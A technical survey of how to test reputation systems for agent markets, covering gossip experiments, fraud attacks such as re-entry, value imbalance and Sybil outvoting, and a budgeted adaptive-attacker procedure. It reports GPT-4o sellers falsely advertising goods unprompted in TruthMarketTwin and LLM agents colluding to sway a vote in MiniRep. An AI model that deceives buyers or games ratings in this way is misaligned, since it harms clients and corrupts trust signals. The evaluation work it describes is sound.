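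In the version with turnover, newcomers replace all the providers five times during the game. The buyer must therefore judge 6n providers in total, and it tries the best two after each change. Direct trial costs 180n, and reports cost 30n + 460.

| Providers | Trying all, no turnover | Reports, no turnover | Trying all, turnover | Reports, turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 185 | 900 | 610 |
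| 20 | 600 | 260 | 3,600 | 1,060 |
| 500 | 15,000 | 2,660 | 90,000 | 15,460 |

With five stable providers, reports cost more than they save. With 20, they save 340, which is less than 0.3 per cent of the average finalist's revenue from a game in 2006. The true saving is smaller, because a buyer can use the opinions it gets while trying out providers. If it would have bought half of those opinions anyway, the saving falls to 70. An entrant could reasonably decide that this was too little to justify working out whose reports to believe. With 500 providers and turnover, trying every provider would use up about 72 per cent of the average finalist's revenue.

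Reports can also be worth using in a test with only a handful of providers, if trying each one is expensive. If an opinion costs 100 instead of 10, trying five stable providers costs 1,500, while using reports costs 725. Hiring an LLM agent for a long programming job may be similarly expensive, and a bad choice may also expose the client's data.

The turnover figures are based on the generous assumption that reports about each newcomer are available as soon as it arrives. In practice, another buyer has to deal with the newcomer first. If providers leave after a few deals, buyers have little to report about them, and reputation loses its value again. A tester should therefore try several turnover rates.

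### Taking the reports away

The simplest way to find out whether a setting needs reputation is to run it with and without reports and compare the scores. Few studies of LLM agents from 2025 and 2026 have done this, and their results differ widely.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, made the comparison with 20 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The agents dealt in pairs and decided after each deal whether to stay in contact. They also rated their partners, in words and with a number from −1 to 1, and could gossip about them. The scenarios were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent promised to share the proceeds with another. The table shows how often agents cooperated, took part or completed a successful investment, averaged over the last five rounds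 of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues use "reputation" for the ratings, including those an agent bases on its own dealings. If reputation means only what others report, it corresponds to the gossip. Removing the gossip lowered the results by only 2 to 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. As in ART, the agents could meet again and learn from experience, so they may have had less need for gossip. The gossip may also have contained few useful warnings, since about 90 per cent of it in the energy scenario was positive.

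Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, found a much larger effect in a donation game where no pair of agents meets twice, so experience with a partner is useless. In each round, one agent can accept a loss to give another a larger benefit, and the recipient then broadcasts a message about the donor to everyone. Without these messages, agents on six of the eight language models never donated, while those on GPT-4o mini donated in 36 per cent of rounds and those on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 8 per cent. With messages, the rates ranged from 60 to 100 per cent across the eight models.

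This gain reflects both how well agents judge partners from reports and the incentive the messages give donors to behave well, because future partners will hear what the donors did.

Together, the two studies suggest that reports matter more when agents rarely meet again. But the studies also used different games and mostly different language models, so they do not isolate the effect of repeat meetings. A tester could isolate it by varying only how likely a pair is to meet again.

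Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the meaning of a report matters by replacing the written messages with a 0 or a 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents weren't told which value was good, and several models still did worse than with written messages even when they were told. Undefined values caused similar problems in ART. Free text avoids some of these problems because a witness can explain what happened, although the reader still has to interpret the explanation.

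Agents must also not know when the game will end. A good reputation is of no use to an agent in the last round, and if everyone expects selfish behaviour then, they have no reason to behave well in the round before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so self-interested agents would not cooperate at all. When Zhu and colleagues announced the length of the game, models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to donate, even with messages. In ART, the number of turns was secret.

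Reports from others do not entirely replace first-hand experience. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a donation game with ten agents that learned by trial and error and did not use language models. Cooperation fell markedly when the agents could not gossip. It never developed when they could not use their own dealings to assess others, which left nothing to tie their reports to what partners had actually done.

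### Interpreting a score that does not fall

If scores stay the same without reports, the setting may not require them, as in ART, or the agents may have had useful reports and failed to use them. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. Reputation was much less effective at sustaining cooperation than repeated play with the same partner, and more detailed information about a partner's past made the results slightly worse. The language models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history.

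A tester can tell the two explanations apart by adding a scripted buyer that receives truthful reports and applies the beta formula. If this buyer earns more with reports than without them, the setting rewards reputation and the LLM agent has failed to take advantage of it. If the scripted buyer gains nothing, the tester should change the setting before drawing conclusions about any agent.

An unchanged score can also mean that the agents found the same information elsewhere. In ART, the free statement of certainty supplied it. An LLM agent may instead look at a provider's price, its description of itself or the name of its underlying model. It may also learn a lot from how a message is written.

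He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, showed that a system can judge messages without any reports about the sender. They assembled more than 20,000 messages, some sound and the rest each with one kind of fault, such as a false claim, a contradiction or irrelevant content. They then trained simple classifiers on a language model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. The classifiers separated sound messages from faulty ones more clearly than GPT-4o did when asked to rate them. If dishonest providers in a test write noticeably worse messages than honest ones, an agent with this ability can avoid them without using reputation.

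These possibilities lead to five checks:

1. Remove the reports and leave everything else unchanged. Repeat both versions often enough to see how much the scores vary by chance.
2. Keep the reports but attach each one to the wrong provider. The agent then reads the same amount of text without learning anything about its partners.
3. Run the scripted buyer with truthful reports and without any.
4. Hide other clues one at a time, including model names and stated confidence, and give all providers messages of similar quality.
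5. Repeat the comparison with several population sizes, rates of turnover and prices for a direct trial.

The fifth check shows where reputation starts to matter. A result from one setting is weak evidence about a marketplace with ten times as many providers. Extreme settings can also mislead. Almost any reputation system will look essential in a game where nobody meets twice, but many real buyers return to suppliers they know.

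### When nobody learns the true quality

ART appraisers learned the true value of every painting at the end of the turn. In the donation game, the recipient sees at once whether the donor gave. This feedback makes direct experience very informative and lets a buyer check a witness's report soon after acting on it.

LLM agents often sell work that is hard to judge. A literature review may omit an important paper, and the client may never find out. Experts may still disagree years later about whether a research report is good. Anyone who tests agents on such work has to decide how to score them and what the buyers in the test should learn about the quality of their purchases.

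A testbed can store the truth without revealing it to the agents. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents act as merchants in a simulated market and write product listings based on real catalogues. The simulator has the full record of each product, so it can identify exactly which claims a merchant has made up. The platform that assigns reputations receives only customer complaints. Some misled customers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake.

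Yang and colleagues designed a rule that lowers a merchant's reputation after each round by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the complaint rate and r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1. The platform forgives complaints up to the level τ, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The factor λ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with a good reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check these merchants less carefully, so the same number of complaints suggests more deception.

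In their market, about 5 per cent of satisfied customers complained by mistake and τ was 0.075, so an honest merchant normally incurred no penalty. With λ at 3.6, the same excess of complaints drew a penalty 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of zero.

The forgiven level, τ, protected honest merchants. They kept all their sales under the new rule, but only 89 per cent when τ was removed from it. They kept 96 per cent under the beta formula and 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty. Yang and colleagues also added the share of buyers misled by false claims to the share of sales that honest merchants lost. This total was lowest under the new rule for all four language models they tested.

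The penalty alone hardly made merchants more honest. They changed their behaviour only when a fall in reputation also added a note to their instructions, saying that their last change to the listing was hurting them and that they should reverse it. When the merchants kept this lesson in memory, the share of made-up claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues attribute the change to self-interest, because merchants whose reputation never fell received no note and kept making things up. But because the note gave both the cause of the fall and the remedy, the experiment provides little evidence that a merchant would learn honesty from a bad rating alone.

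The platform also needs to know how many complaints are mistaken. Yang and colleagues estimate this from the merchants with the lowest complaint rates, which works if nearly honest merchants are the largest group. That condition may not hold, because in their own results 63 to 80 per cent of the claims that merchants added under competitive pressure were false, even though their instructions told them to be honest. If liars are common, the platform can base the estimate on a smaller group of merchants, but it would first have to know that liars are common.

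Two further assumptions remain untested. Yang and colleagues chose how quickly buyers become less vigilant as a merchant's reputation rises, rather than estimating it from data. They also assumed that merchants don't work together, though merchants who did might file false complaints against a rival.

For work such as research, the rule's most serious limit is that it depends on misled buyers noticing and complaining. With 5 per cent mistaken complaints and the same margin of forgiveness, it stops working when only about 7.5 per cent of misled buyers complain, because deception then can't be told apart from mistaken complaints. Clients who buy a flawed literature review may well complain less often than that.

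The method also requires ground truth. Yang and colleagues needed the simulator's product records to show that buyers were better off. For written work, a tester can plant known errors in the source material and count how many the agent reports, or ask questions whose answers can be checked later. These scores don't measure originality or good judgement, which may be what the client is paying for.

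The tester can then vary what buyers learn while keeping the scoring the same. In one version buyers see the true quality after each deal, in another only several rounds later, and in a third they receive only complaints. If an agent chooses partners well in the first version and badly in the third, its success depended on feedback that buyers of research or advice seldom get.

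## Testing against adversaries that adapt

Under the rule that Yang and colleagues designed for their product market, a merchant loses no reputation if its complaint rate is 7.5 per cent or less. If 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and half of misled buyers complain, a merchant that knew the rule could mislead about one buyer in 18 and stay within that limit. A tester is unlikely to find a gap like this without an adversary that looks for it.

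Tests use two kinds of dishonest agent. A scripted adversary follows a plan that the tester wrote before the test, regardless of how the trust model responds. An adaptive adversary knows the trust model's rules and changes its behaviour to defeat them. Its designer may make the changes between runs, or the agent may make them itself.

### What scripted liars can show

In the Alpha testbed of Jelenc and colleagues, witnesses can report in five ways. Suppose a witness privately rates a seller at 0.8. A truthful witness reports 0.8, and a complementary one reports the opposite, 0.2. One that exaggerates upwards might report 0.9, and one that exaggerates downwards might report 0.6. The fifth kind reports a random number.

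Scripts like these need few resources to run, and they test every trust model against exactly the same lies. They also isolate one fault at a time, so a tester can see, for example, that a model handles random reports but not exaggerated ones. If a model fails against these scripts, there is no need to test it against cleverer adversaries.

Passing a test against liars that never change their method means much less than passing one against liars that adapt, because a fixed method is easy to correct for. A complementary witness, for example, always reports 1 minus its true opinion. A buyer that recognises this can subtract each report from 1 and recover the opinion, which makes the witness as useful as an honest one. Consistent exaggeration is nearly as easy to undo. A paid liar might instead report truthfully on 19 sellers to earn credibility and lie only about the twentieth, whose owner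 is paying it.

### Cheating with ordinary sales

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) attacked five trust models using only sellers who made honest sales to gain time and credibility, took money without delivering, and opened new accounts. All the buyers reported truthfully, and every buyer could see every report. Most research at the time concentrated on lying witnesses, so the test left out the problem that the models' designers had worked on hardest.

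The ART testbed was unsuitable for testing these attacks. Its appraisers both bought and sold, which made it hard to isolate the effect of a selling strategy. Every opinion also cost the same, so an agent could not sell cheap goods honestly and cheat on expensive ones. Kerr and Cohen therefore simulated a market with 1,000 products at different prices, 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was honest, one cheated at random half the time, and one used the attack under test. Buyers paid in advance and discovered a fraud only 14 days later. Each simulation ran for 1,000 days.

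Three of the models combined a buyer's own experience with reports: the Beta Reputation System, Travos, and a model by Bin Yu and Singh that tracks how much evidence is missing. In the fourth, by Tran and Cohen, buyers learned only from their own purchases. The fifth, Basic Trunits, was Kerr and Cohen's own. In it, sellers must stake units of trust on each sale, and they get the units back with a bonus if they are honest or lose them if they cheat.

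Kerr and Cohen ran four attacks separately:

- Reputation lag: the seller is honest for 45 days and then cheats for 15, mostly before the first complaints arrive. It then abandons its accounts and opens new ones.
- Re-entry: the seller never delivers anything. It cheats under one account until the account is of no more use and then opens another.
- Value imbalance: the seller delivers small orders and cheats on large ones, while keeping enough honest sales on record to look reliable.
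- Proliferation: the seller offers the same product through many accounts. A buyer choosing at random between one honest account and nine controlled by the attacker will pick the attacker 90 per cent of the time.

They also described two weaknesses that they did not test separately. The first is that a buyer that relies on its own experience has no protection until it has found some honest sellers. The second is that a seller can cheat freely just before it leaves the market.

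The table gives the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the second half of each simulation. A figure above 100 per cent means cheating pays better than honesty. The last column combines all the attacks except proliferation.

| Trust model | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Value imbalance | Proliferation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
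| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 5,573% | 146% | 332% | 6,765% |
| Beta Reputation System | 63% | 59% | 229% | 126% | 307% | 288% |
| Travos | 58% | 74% | 310% | 225% | 318% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 263% | 200% | 492% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 292% | 35% | 521% | 578% |

Random cheating was the usual test at the time, and four of the five models passed it. All five failed against re-entry, proliferation and the combined attack.

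The profits are so large partly because a seller that shipped nothing had no costs and kept the whole price, while an honest seller in this market kept 25 per cent of it. A seller that always cheated could therefore match an honest seller's profit with a quarter of the sales. Against the Beta Reputation System, re-entry attackers sold only 57 per cent as much as honest sellers but earned 2.3 times as much. A tester who measured only how often buyers chose an honest seller would have missed the attackers' higher profits.

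Re-entry also made it harder for buyers to learn, since what they knew about an attacker became useless once it opened a new account. Because the attackers never intended to deliver, they could advertise every product in the market, including those they couldn't make. Their offers crowded out the honest ones, so buyers seldom found a seller worth returning to.

Travos did worse than the similar Beta Reputation System against all the attacks. Travos gives weight to a witness's reports only after the witness has proved reliable, and it ignores reports once the buyer has enough experience of its own. Both precautions help when witnesses lie, but the witnesses in this test were honest, so the precautions delayed true warnings. The ranking of the two models could easily reverse with lying witnesses, so a tester needs attacks with honest witnesses and attacks with lying ones.

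Keeping a trust model's rules secret would not have protected it, because an attacker did not have to know which model it faced. In the combined attack, each seller opened several accounts and used a different method with each. The seller earned money from the accounts that worked, and keeping the others cost nothing.

These adversaries were still scripted, as defined above, because Kerr and Cohen chose the lengths of the honest and dishonest periods arbitrarily and never tuned them. They acknowledge that an attack proves a weakness exists if it succeeds but proves nothing if it fails. The Beta Reputation System held reputation-lag attackers to 59 per cent of an honest seller's profit, but attackers on a different timetable might have beaten it.

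The market was also harsh, since two thirds of the sellers were dishonest at least some of the time and new accounts were free. A fee or an identity check for each account would make re-entry and proliferation less profitable, but it would have less effect on value imbalance, which needs only one account.

Kerr and Cohen (2009) then turned this simulation into a general testbed called TREET. They considered ART a successful platform for competitions but less suitable for experiments on individual trust models. In TREET, researchers could test their own model against the attacks that had defeated earlier models.

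### One large fraud and a well-timed series

The beta formula shows why value imbalance works. A seller completes twenty honest sales of $10 each and then takes $1,000 for goods it never sends. With p = 20 and n = 1, its score is

(20 + 1) / (20 + 1 + 2) = 21/23, or about 0.91.

Before the fraud, the seller's score was 21/22, or about 0.95. The seller has now delivered goods worth $200 and stolen $1,000, but still scores higher than a seller with eight good sales and no bad ones, whose score is 0.90.

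Weighting each sale by its value largely fixes this problem. If every $10 counts as one outcome, the fraud adds 100 to n instead of 1, and the score falls to 21/122, or about 0.17. Basic Trunits similarly ties its updates to the value of the sale, and it was the only model in Kerr and Cohen's test that made value imbalance unprofitable.

Giving old outcomes less weight also lets a seller rebuild its score after cheating. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a seller with a long honest record scores 11/12, or 0.92. One fraud lowers this to 10/12, or 0.83, but 17 more honest sales bring it back above 0.9. The seller can repeat this cycle indefinitely and show a score of at least 0.9 to every buyer it cheats.

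Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that an attacker can exploit any of four types of trust model forever, including Yu and Singh's, by choosing the right cycle of good and bad conduct. No single fixed cycle can do so against a fifth model, AER. That is an improvement, but the result covers only attackers that keep to one cycle, and an adaptive attacker would vary it.

### Language-model sellers with a reason to cheat

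A programmer has to write each of these attacks for a conventional agent, but an LLM agent might think of them itself. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers. All of them ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers ran each version of the market five times, for ten rounds each time.

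Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's counts of positive and negative ratings, but learned the real quality only after paying. The platform set the prices. High-quality goods cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and were worth $12 to a buyer. Low-quality goods cost $2, sold for $3 and were worth $4.

| Real quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
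|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |
| High | Low | −$1 | $9 |

Cheating was even more attractive over a whole round, because each seller had $18 to spend on production. A seller could make four high-quality items and earn $16, or make nine low-quality items, advertise them as high quality and earn $54.

Nobody told the sellers to cheat. In every round, Lei and colleagues asked each seller about the five weaknesses that Kerr and Cohen described, then removed the questions and answers from the seller's memory. Each question offered an honest option and a dishonest one. The table shows how often sellers picked the dishonest option when ratings were the only check on cheating.

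| Weakness | Dishonest option | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality in the final round to maximise profit | 100% |
| Re-entry | Erase many bad reviews by starting again with a clean record | 63% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers cannot see the seller's history | 43% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Reputation lag | Act dishonestly until the ratings become visible | 16% |

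These figures probably overstate the sellers' intentions. Every seller read in the re-entry question that it had collected many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not it had. The value-imbalance question was about price cuts, which the market did not allow, and cutting prices to win customers is not dishonest in itself. The exit question included a motive along with the act. A seller could also choose a scheme from a list of two options without ever having considered it before.

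The sellers' behaviour is better evidence. They falsely advertised 26 per cent of the items they listed as high quality, and used the re-entry option 10.6 times per run, or in about a tenth of their 100 decisions. In the reputation-only runs that Lei and colleagues compared with another set of rules, about 13 per cent of listings were false. So GPT-4o cheated without being instructed to, but much less than the payoffs encouraged. The difference between 13 and 26 per cent also shows how uncertain any single figure from this market is.

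The other set of rules added warrants. A seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received low-quality goods could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability c, the seller's expected profit is 6 − 8c, which is less than the honest profit of $4 when c is above one quarter.

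| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items falsely sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality items sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants resemble the stakes in Basic Trunits but have the advantage that a cheat must put up their own money for every deposit. Basic Trunits gave each new account some free units, which a cheat could use up before opening another account.

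Yet warrants were voluntary, so sellers in this market still had a reason to cheat. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, with or without a warrant. As Lei and colleagues point out, a seller interested only in profit would advertise low-quality goods as high quality, offer no warrant and keep the full $6. An adaptive adversary would have found this strategy, but the sellers mostly did not use it. Their instructions in the warrant market spelled out the penalty for misleading claims, and that text may have influenced them as much as the penalty itself.

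Ratings were ineffective for the same reason. Every item sold, so a seller with a terrible record earned as much as one with a perfect record, though sellers were told in their instructions that a good rating might attract more buyers. A test of whether reputation restrains sellers has to limit buyers' money so that sellers with bad ratings lose sales.

Lei and colleagues also posted alarming messages to the sellers, for example about an overdue loan or rising platform fees, without changing the actual payoffs. With ratings only, sellers then made between 7 and 10 false sales per run. With warrants, they made none after the message about fees and one after the message about debt, but eight after a warning that competitors were cutting prices. The pressured sellers cheated less than sellers without pressure, who cheated 45.8 times, perhaps because the versions with pressure also let sellers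 talk to one another. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the messages from the effect of communication between sellers.

Five runs of an older model provide little evidence about how sellers built on current models would behave. A more capable model might detect that ratings had no effect on sales and cheat in every round, or its training might make it more honest than GPT-4o. A tester could easily rerun the market with a newer model and a smaller budget for buyers.

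### When dishonest raters become the majority

Sellers were the only attackers in both markets. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) also examined dishonest raters. They built Cairn, a service where LLM agents look up and rate data sources, tools and other agents. Cairn uses the beta formula with forgetting, which halves a rating's weight every three days. It also pulls the score towards 0.5 when there are few ratings, so a single rating of zero lowers a newcomer's score only from 0.5 to 0.458.

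In the simulation, agents chose one another for tasks and rated the results. They followed six scripts:

- Honest agents always answered correctly and rated truthfully.
- Faulty agents answered correctly only some of the time but rated truthfully.
- Persistent liars always answered wrongly, though their ratings were truthful.
- Slanderers answered wrongly and gave everyone else a rating of zero.
- Colluders answered correctly only for members of their own group, whom they gave top ratings, and gave everyone else zero.
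- Camouflaged agents answered correctly at first and wrongly later.

Chard and colleagues repeated each experiment with 100 random seeds, so chance affects these averages much less than those from TruthMarketTwin. Cairn did well against agents whose only misbehaviour was giving bad answers. Its scores for faulty agents differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average, and it detected 95 per cent of camouflaged agents before the simulation ended.

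Slander and collusion had little effect while the dishonest raters were a minority. As they approached half of all raters, Cairn abruptly began to class almost every honest agent as bad. The beta formula explains why. An honest agent with six ratings of 1 and four of 0 scores 7/12, or 0.58. With four ratings of 1 and six of 0, it scores 5/12, or 0.42. This small drop takes the score below 0.5, and it happens to every honest agent at about the same time. A test with 20 or 30 per cent dishonest raters would have shown no sign of this failure.

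The security of such a system therefore depends on how hard it is to become the majority. In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities to multiply its ratings. If an item has only five honest ratings, six extra identities may be enough to outvote them.

Because the raters followed scripts, the simulation did not include attackers who exploit the way Cairn discounts old ratings. Suppose ten honest agents praise a tool, and nobody rates it again for six days. Their ratings now count as only 2.5, so three new ratings of zero would bring the tool's score below 0.5. An attacker that knew the half-life could therefore wait and then outvote ten honest raters with three identities.

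Detection also depended heavily on how agents used the scores. Chard and colleagues measured it with F1, which is 1 only when the system flags every liar and no honest agent. F1 was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone who scored below 0.5 or had too few ratings, because they stopped dealing with suspects and so gathered no further evidence against them. A strict filter may protect each client, but the system needs someone to keep testing doubtful agents.

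### Attackers that choose the most damaging lie

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an adaptive adversary. Ten LLM agents, three of them malicious, answer the same question, and a program combines their answers, giving more weight to agents with better reputations. If each malicious agent has built up a weight of 1 and each honest agent has a weight of 0.4, the malicious agents outvote the honest ones by 3 to 2.8.

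Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks, partly following the classification in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru. In the simplest attack, the malicious agents all give the same randomly chosen wrong answer. In the optimised version, they search for the wrong answer they expect to influence the final result most. In other attacks, they reach the same false conclusion by different arguments, behave well until they have a good reputation, or change one small detail in a correct answer.

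The defence, MiniRep, checks each new answer as well as the agent's record. It uses a small language model to check whether the answer looks correct and a second program to detect signs of manipulation. MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, since they may make the same errors.

Each of the three sets of tasks had 112 attack conditions. On competition mathematics, MiniRep averaged 62.0 per cent correct under attack, against 54.4 for the best alternative, the beta formula. It also led the best alternative by 7.5 points when nobody attacked, so much of its advantage may come from picking better answers in general. On programming tasks, its lead under attack was 0.2 points. On a task that involved labelling the emotions in a text, MiniRep scored 33.0 and the beta formula 35.8 in one condition where the attackers controlled the strongest models and used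 optimised collusion.

The attackers could optimise their lies, but they couldn't study MiniRep's decisions and try again. Every method received the same stored answers, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out attacks aimed at MiniRep's own checks, such as an answer written to convince the small model that judges it. Zhang and colleagues also used their list of attacks both to design and to test MiniRep, as many designers of trust models did before 2004. The results show that MiniRep can handle the attacks it was built for, at least in mathematics.

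### Borrowing a reputation from another skill

An agent that is good at taking notes may be useless at making phone calls, so some researchers propose a separate score for each skill. There is often too little evidence for every skill, however, and the system then has to borrow some from related ones. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied what an attacker can do with this. For an agent with records in two related skills, their estimate for the first is

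(n₁ × s₁ + β × n₂ × s₂) / (n₁ + β × n₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tasks the agent has done in each skill, and s₁ and s₂ are its average results. β is the weight given to evidence from the second skill. Xia and Wang set it to 0.1, so ten note-taking tasks count as much as one phone task.

β has no effect when an agent has never tried a phone task. With n₁ = 0, β and n₂ cancel out and the estimate is s₂, so one perfect note-taking task gives the agent a perfect score for phone tasks.

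Xia and Wang calculated the effect using published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The attacker caused the system to send phone tasks to an agent that could not do them instead of to the best agent, which raised the loss of competence from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the number of note-taking tasks did not help, because one was enough. Estimating from the data how closely the two skills are related did not help either, because they were closely related among the honest agents, so the system kept borrowing evidence from one skill to judge the other.

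The attack also distorted the evaluation. In the honest data, separate scores for each skill outperformed a single overall score by 0.19. When the comparison included the attacker's record, the separate scores appeared to do 0.06 worse than the overall score. Testers should therefore compute such baselines from honest agents only.

One defence reduced the loss to zero by lending no evidence to an agent that has never tried the skill in question. However, an attacker that knows this rule can qualify by deliberately failing one phone task. With that failure and 24 perfect note-taking tasks, its estimate is 2.4/3.4, or 0.71. It needs 90 perfect note-taking tasks to match an honest agent with an estimate of 0.9. The defence therefore increases the number of tasks the attack requires from one to 91, and reporting that increase is more useful than calling the system secure or insecure.

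### A test with a budget

In many areas of computer security, defences that stopped every attack in their original tests have failed once attackers could study them and adapt. The following procedure gives the attacker that chance and measures what it has to spend:

1. Disclose the rules. For a formula, this means the equations and all the settings. For an LLM agent, it means the instructions, the tools, the contents of its memory and the name of the underlying model.
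2. Define the distortion. The goal might be to rank a provider with a true quality of 0.2 above one with 0.8, or to divert a tenth of all spending to it.
3. Set a budget for identities, deals, money and practice runs.
4. Let the attacker play a round, study the results and revise its method. Repeat this until the budget runs out. Keep the trust model unchanged meanwhile.
5. Run the attacker's best method several times in new markets that it has not practised on.
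6. Report the lowest cost at which it achieved the distortion, and the damage it did at several smaller budgets.

Practice runs matter more with LLM agents than with older trust models. An attacker can find the weakness in Xia and Wang's formula with a line of algebra, but nobody can calculate which flattering paragraph will persuade a language model. The attacker has to try many versions on a copy of the agent, so the number of tries is part of the effort the attack requires. The attacker should be allowed to write false reviews as well as give false ratings.

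The attacker needs to choose its own method, as the earlier example of the $1,000 fraud shows. Suppose buyers accept any seller with a score of at least 0.9, and a seller wants to stay above that threshold or at it after the fraud. If all sales count equally, the seller first needs 17 honest sales of $10. If sales are weighted by value, it needs 908. A tester whose attacker follows a fixed script for exploiting value imbalance would conclude that weighting by value makes the fraud require more than 50 times as many honest sales.

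Under either rule, eight honest sales of $10 give a new account a score of 0.9, so an adaptive attacker would stop trying to keep its score. It could commit the fraud, abandon the account and start again. The easiest attack still takes eight sales and one new identity, so the rule change achieves much less than the scripted attack suggested. Charging for identities would now help more than refining the formula.

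The example also shows why money alone is a poor measure of what an attack requires. At a margin of 25 per cent, eight honest sales earn the attacker $20. Preparing the fraud therefore loses it no money, but takes time and ties up $60 in goods until the buyers pay. A report should list the identities, days and working capital an attack required, along with its net cost. Testers can take prices for identities and fake deals from live registries, where researchers have begun to measure the cost of manipulation on real transactions. Attacks on the test's own software should be tested separately, because they reveal nothing about the trust model.

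### Two objections

Testing against adaptive attackers is useful even though one with unlimited resources will defeat any reputation system. Xia and Wang note that Cheng and Friedman proved part of this limit in 2005, showing that no reputation formula that treats all identities alike can be completely proof against Sybil attacks. But real attackers want to make a profit, so a system that costs $5,000 to manipulate is good enough for a market in $50 jobs, unless one manipulation can be used against many clients. Giving the attacker a budget lets the tester make this comparison, and the tester should set the budget with the value of the target in mind.

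The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the measured cost depends on how good the attacker is, so a high figure may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. The figure is only an upper limit on the true cost, because a more skilled attacker may find a cheaper method. Two trust models are also hard to compare if their attackers differed in skill or effort. An attacker built on a language model may refuse to deceive anyone, which would make the system look secure even if its defence is weak.

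A tester can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Several independent attackers should work on each model with the same budget, and the tester should report the lowest cost any of them achieves. Each attacker should first try a system with a known flaw, such as Xia and Wang's formula without its defence. If an attacker cannot find that flaw, its failure against other systems is weak evidence that they are secure. The tester should also try every successful attack on all the other models, as Kerr and Cohen did with theirs, and publish the methods so that later attackers can start from them. If a later attack costs less, the tester should lower the published figure.

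## Checking simulations against live agent registries

The ART testbed's designers had no live market of software agents to compare it with, so they had to guess how many appraisers would lie, how much they would lose by lying, and how much feedback a buyer could expect. Since January 2026, evaluators have been able to check such guesses against ERC-8004, whose public registries show who has rated which agent.

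### What ERC-8004 records

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed three registries in *ERC-8004*:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats the job and has money at stake.

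The registries run on blockchains, public ledgers whose past entries nobody can delete. The first two went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. The validation registry has lagged behind, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) left it out because it held almost no data.

A feedback record lists the rated agent, the reviewer's account, a number and two short tags describing what the number measures, such as uptime. It can also link to a file with details of the task and proof of payment, but the registry does not require or check this file. Anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator can submit a record.

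An earlier draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, limited the number to between 0 and 100 and required the rated agent to sign an authorisation for each client. The deployed version has neither rule. The authorisation would have made it harder for strangers to slander an agent, but an owner could still have authorised fake clients of its own. According to the draft's security notes, Sybil attacks would remain possible.

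The designers expected outside services to work out which reviewers to believe. The registry can average the numbers reviewers give an agent, but only for reviewers the caller lists.

### Who writes the feedback

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on the three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of them placeholders. Only 3 per cent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BSC and 15 per cent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

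A new account needs some currency to pay transaction fees. To find Sybils, they therefore traced each reviewer's account back to the account that had first sent it money, and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. They did not count smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as a shared source, because a contract may fund accounts for unrelated users.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
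|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
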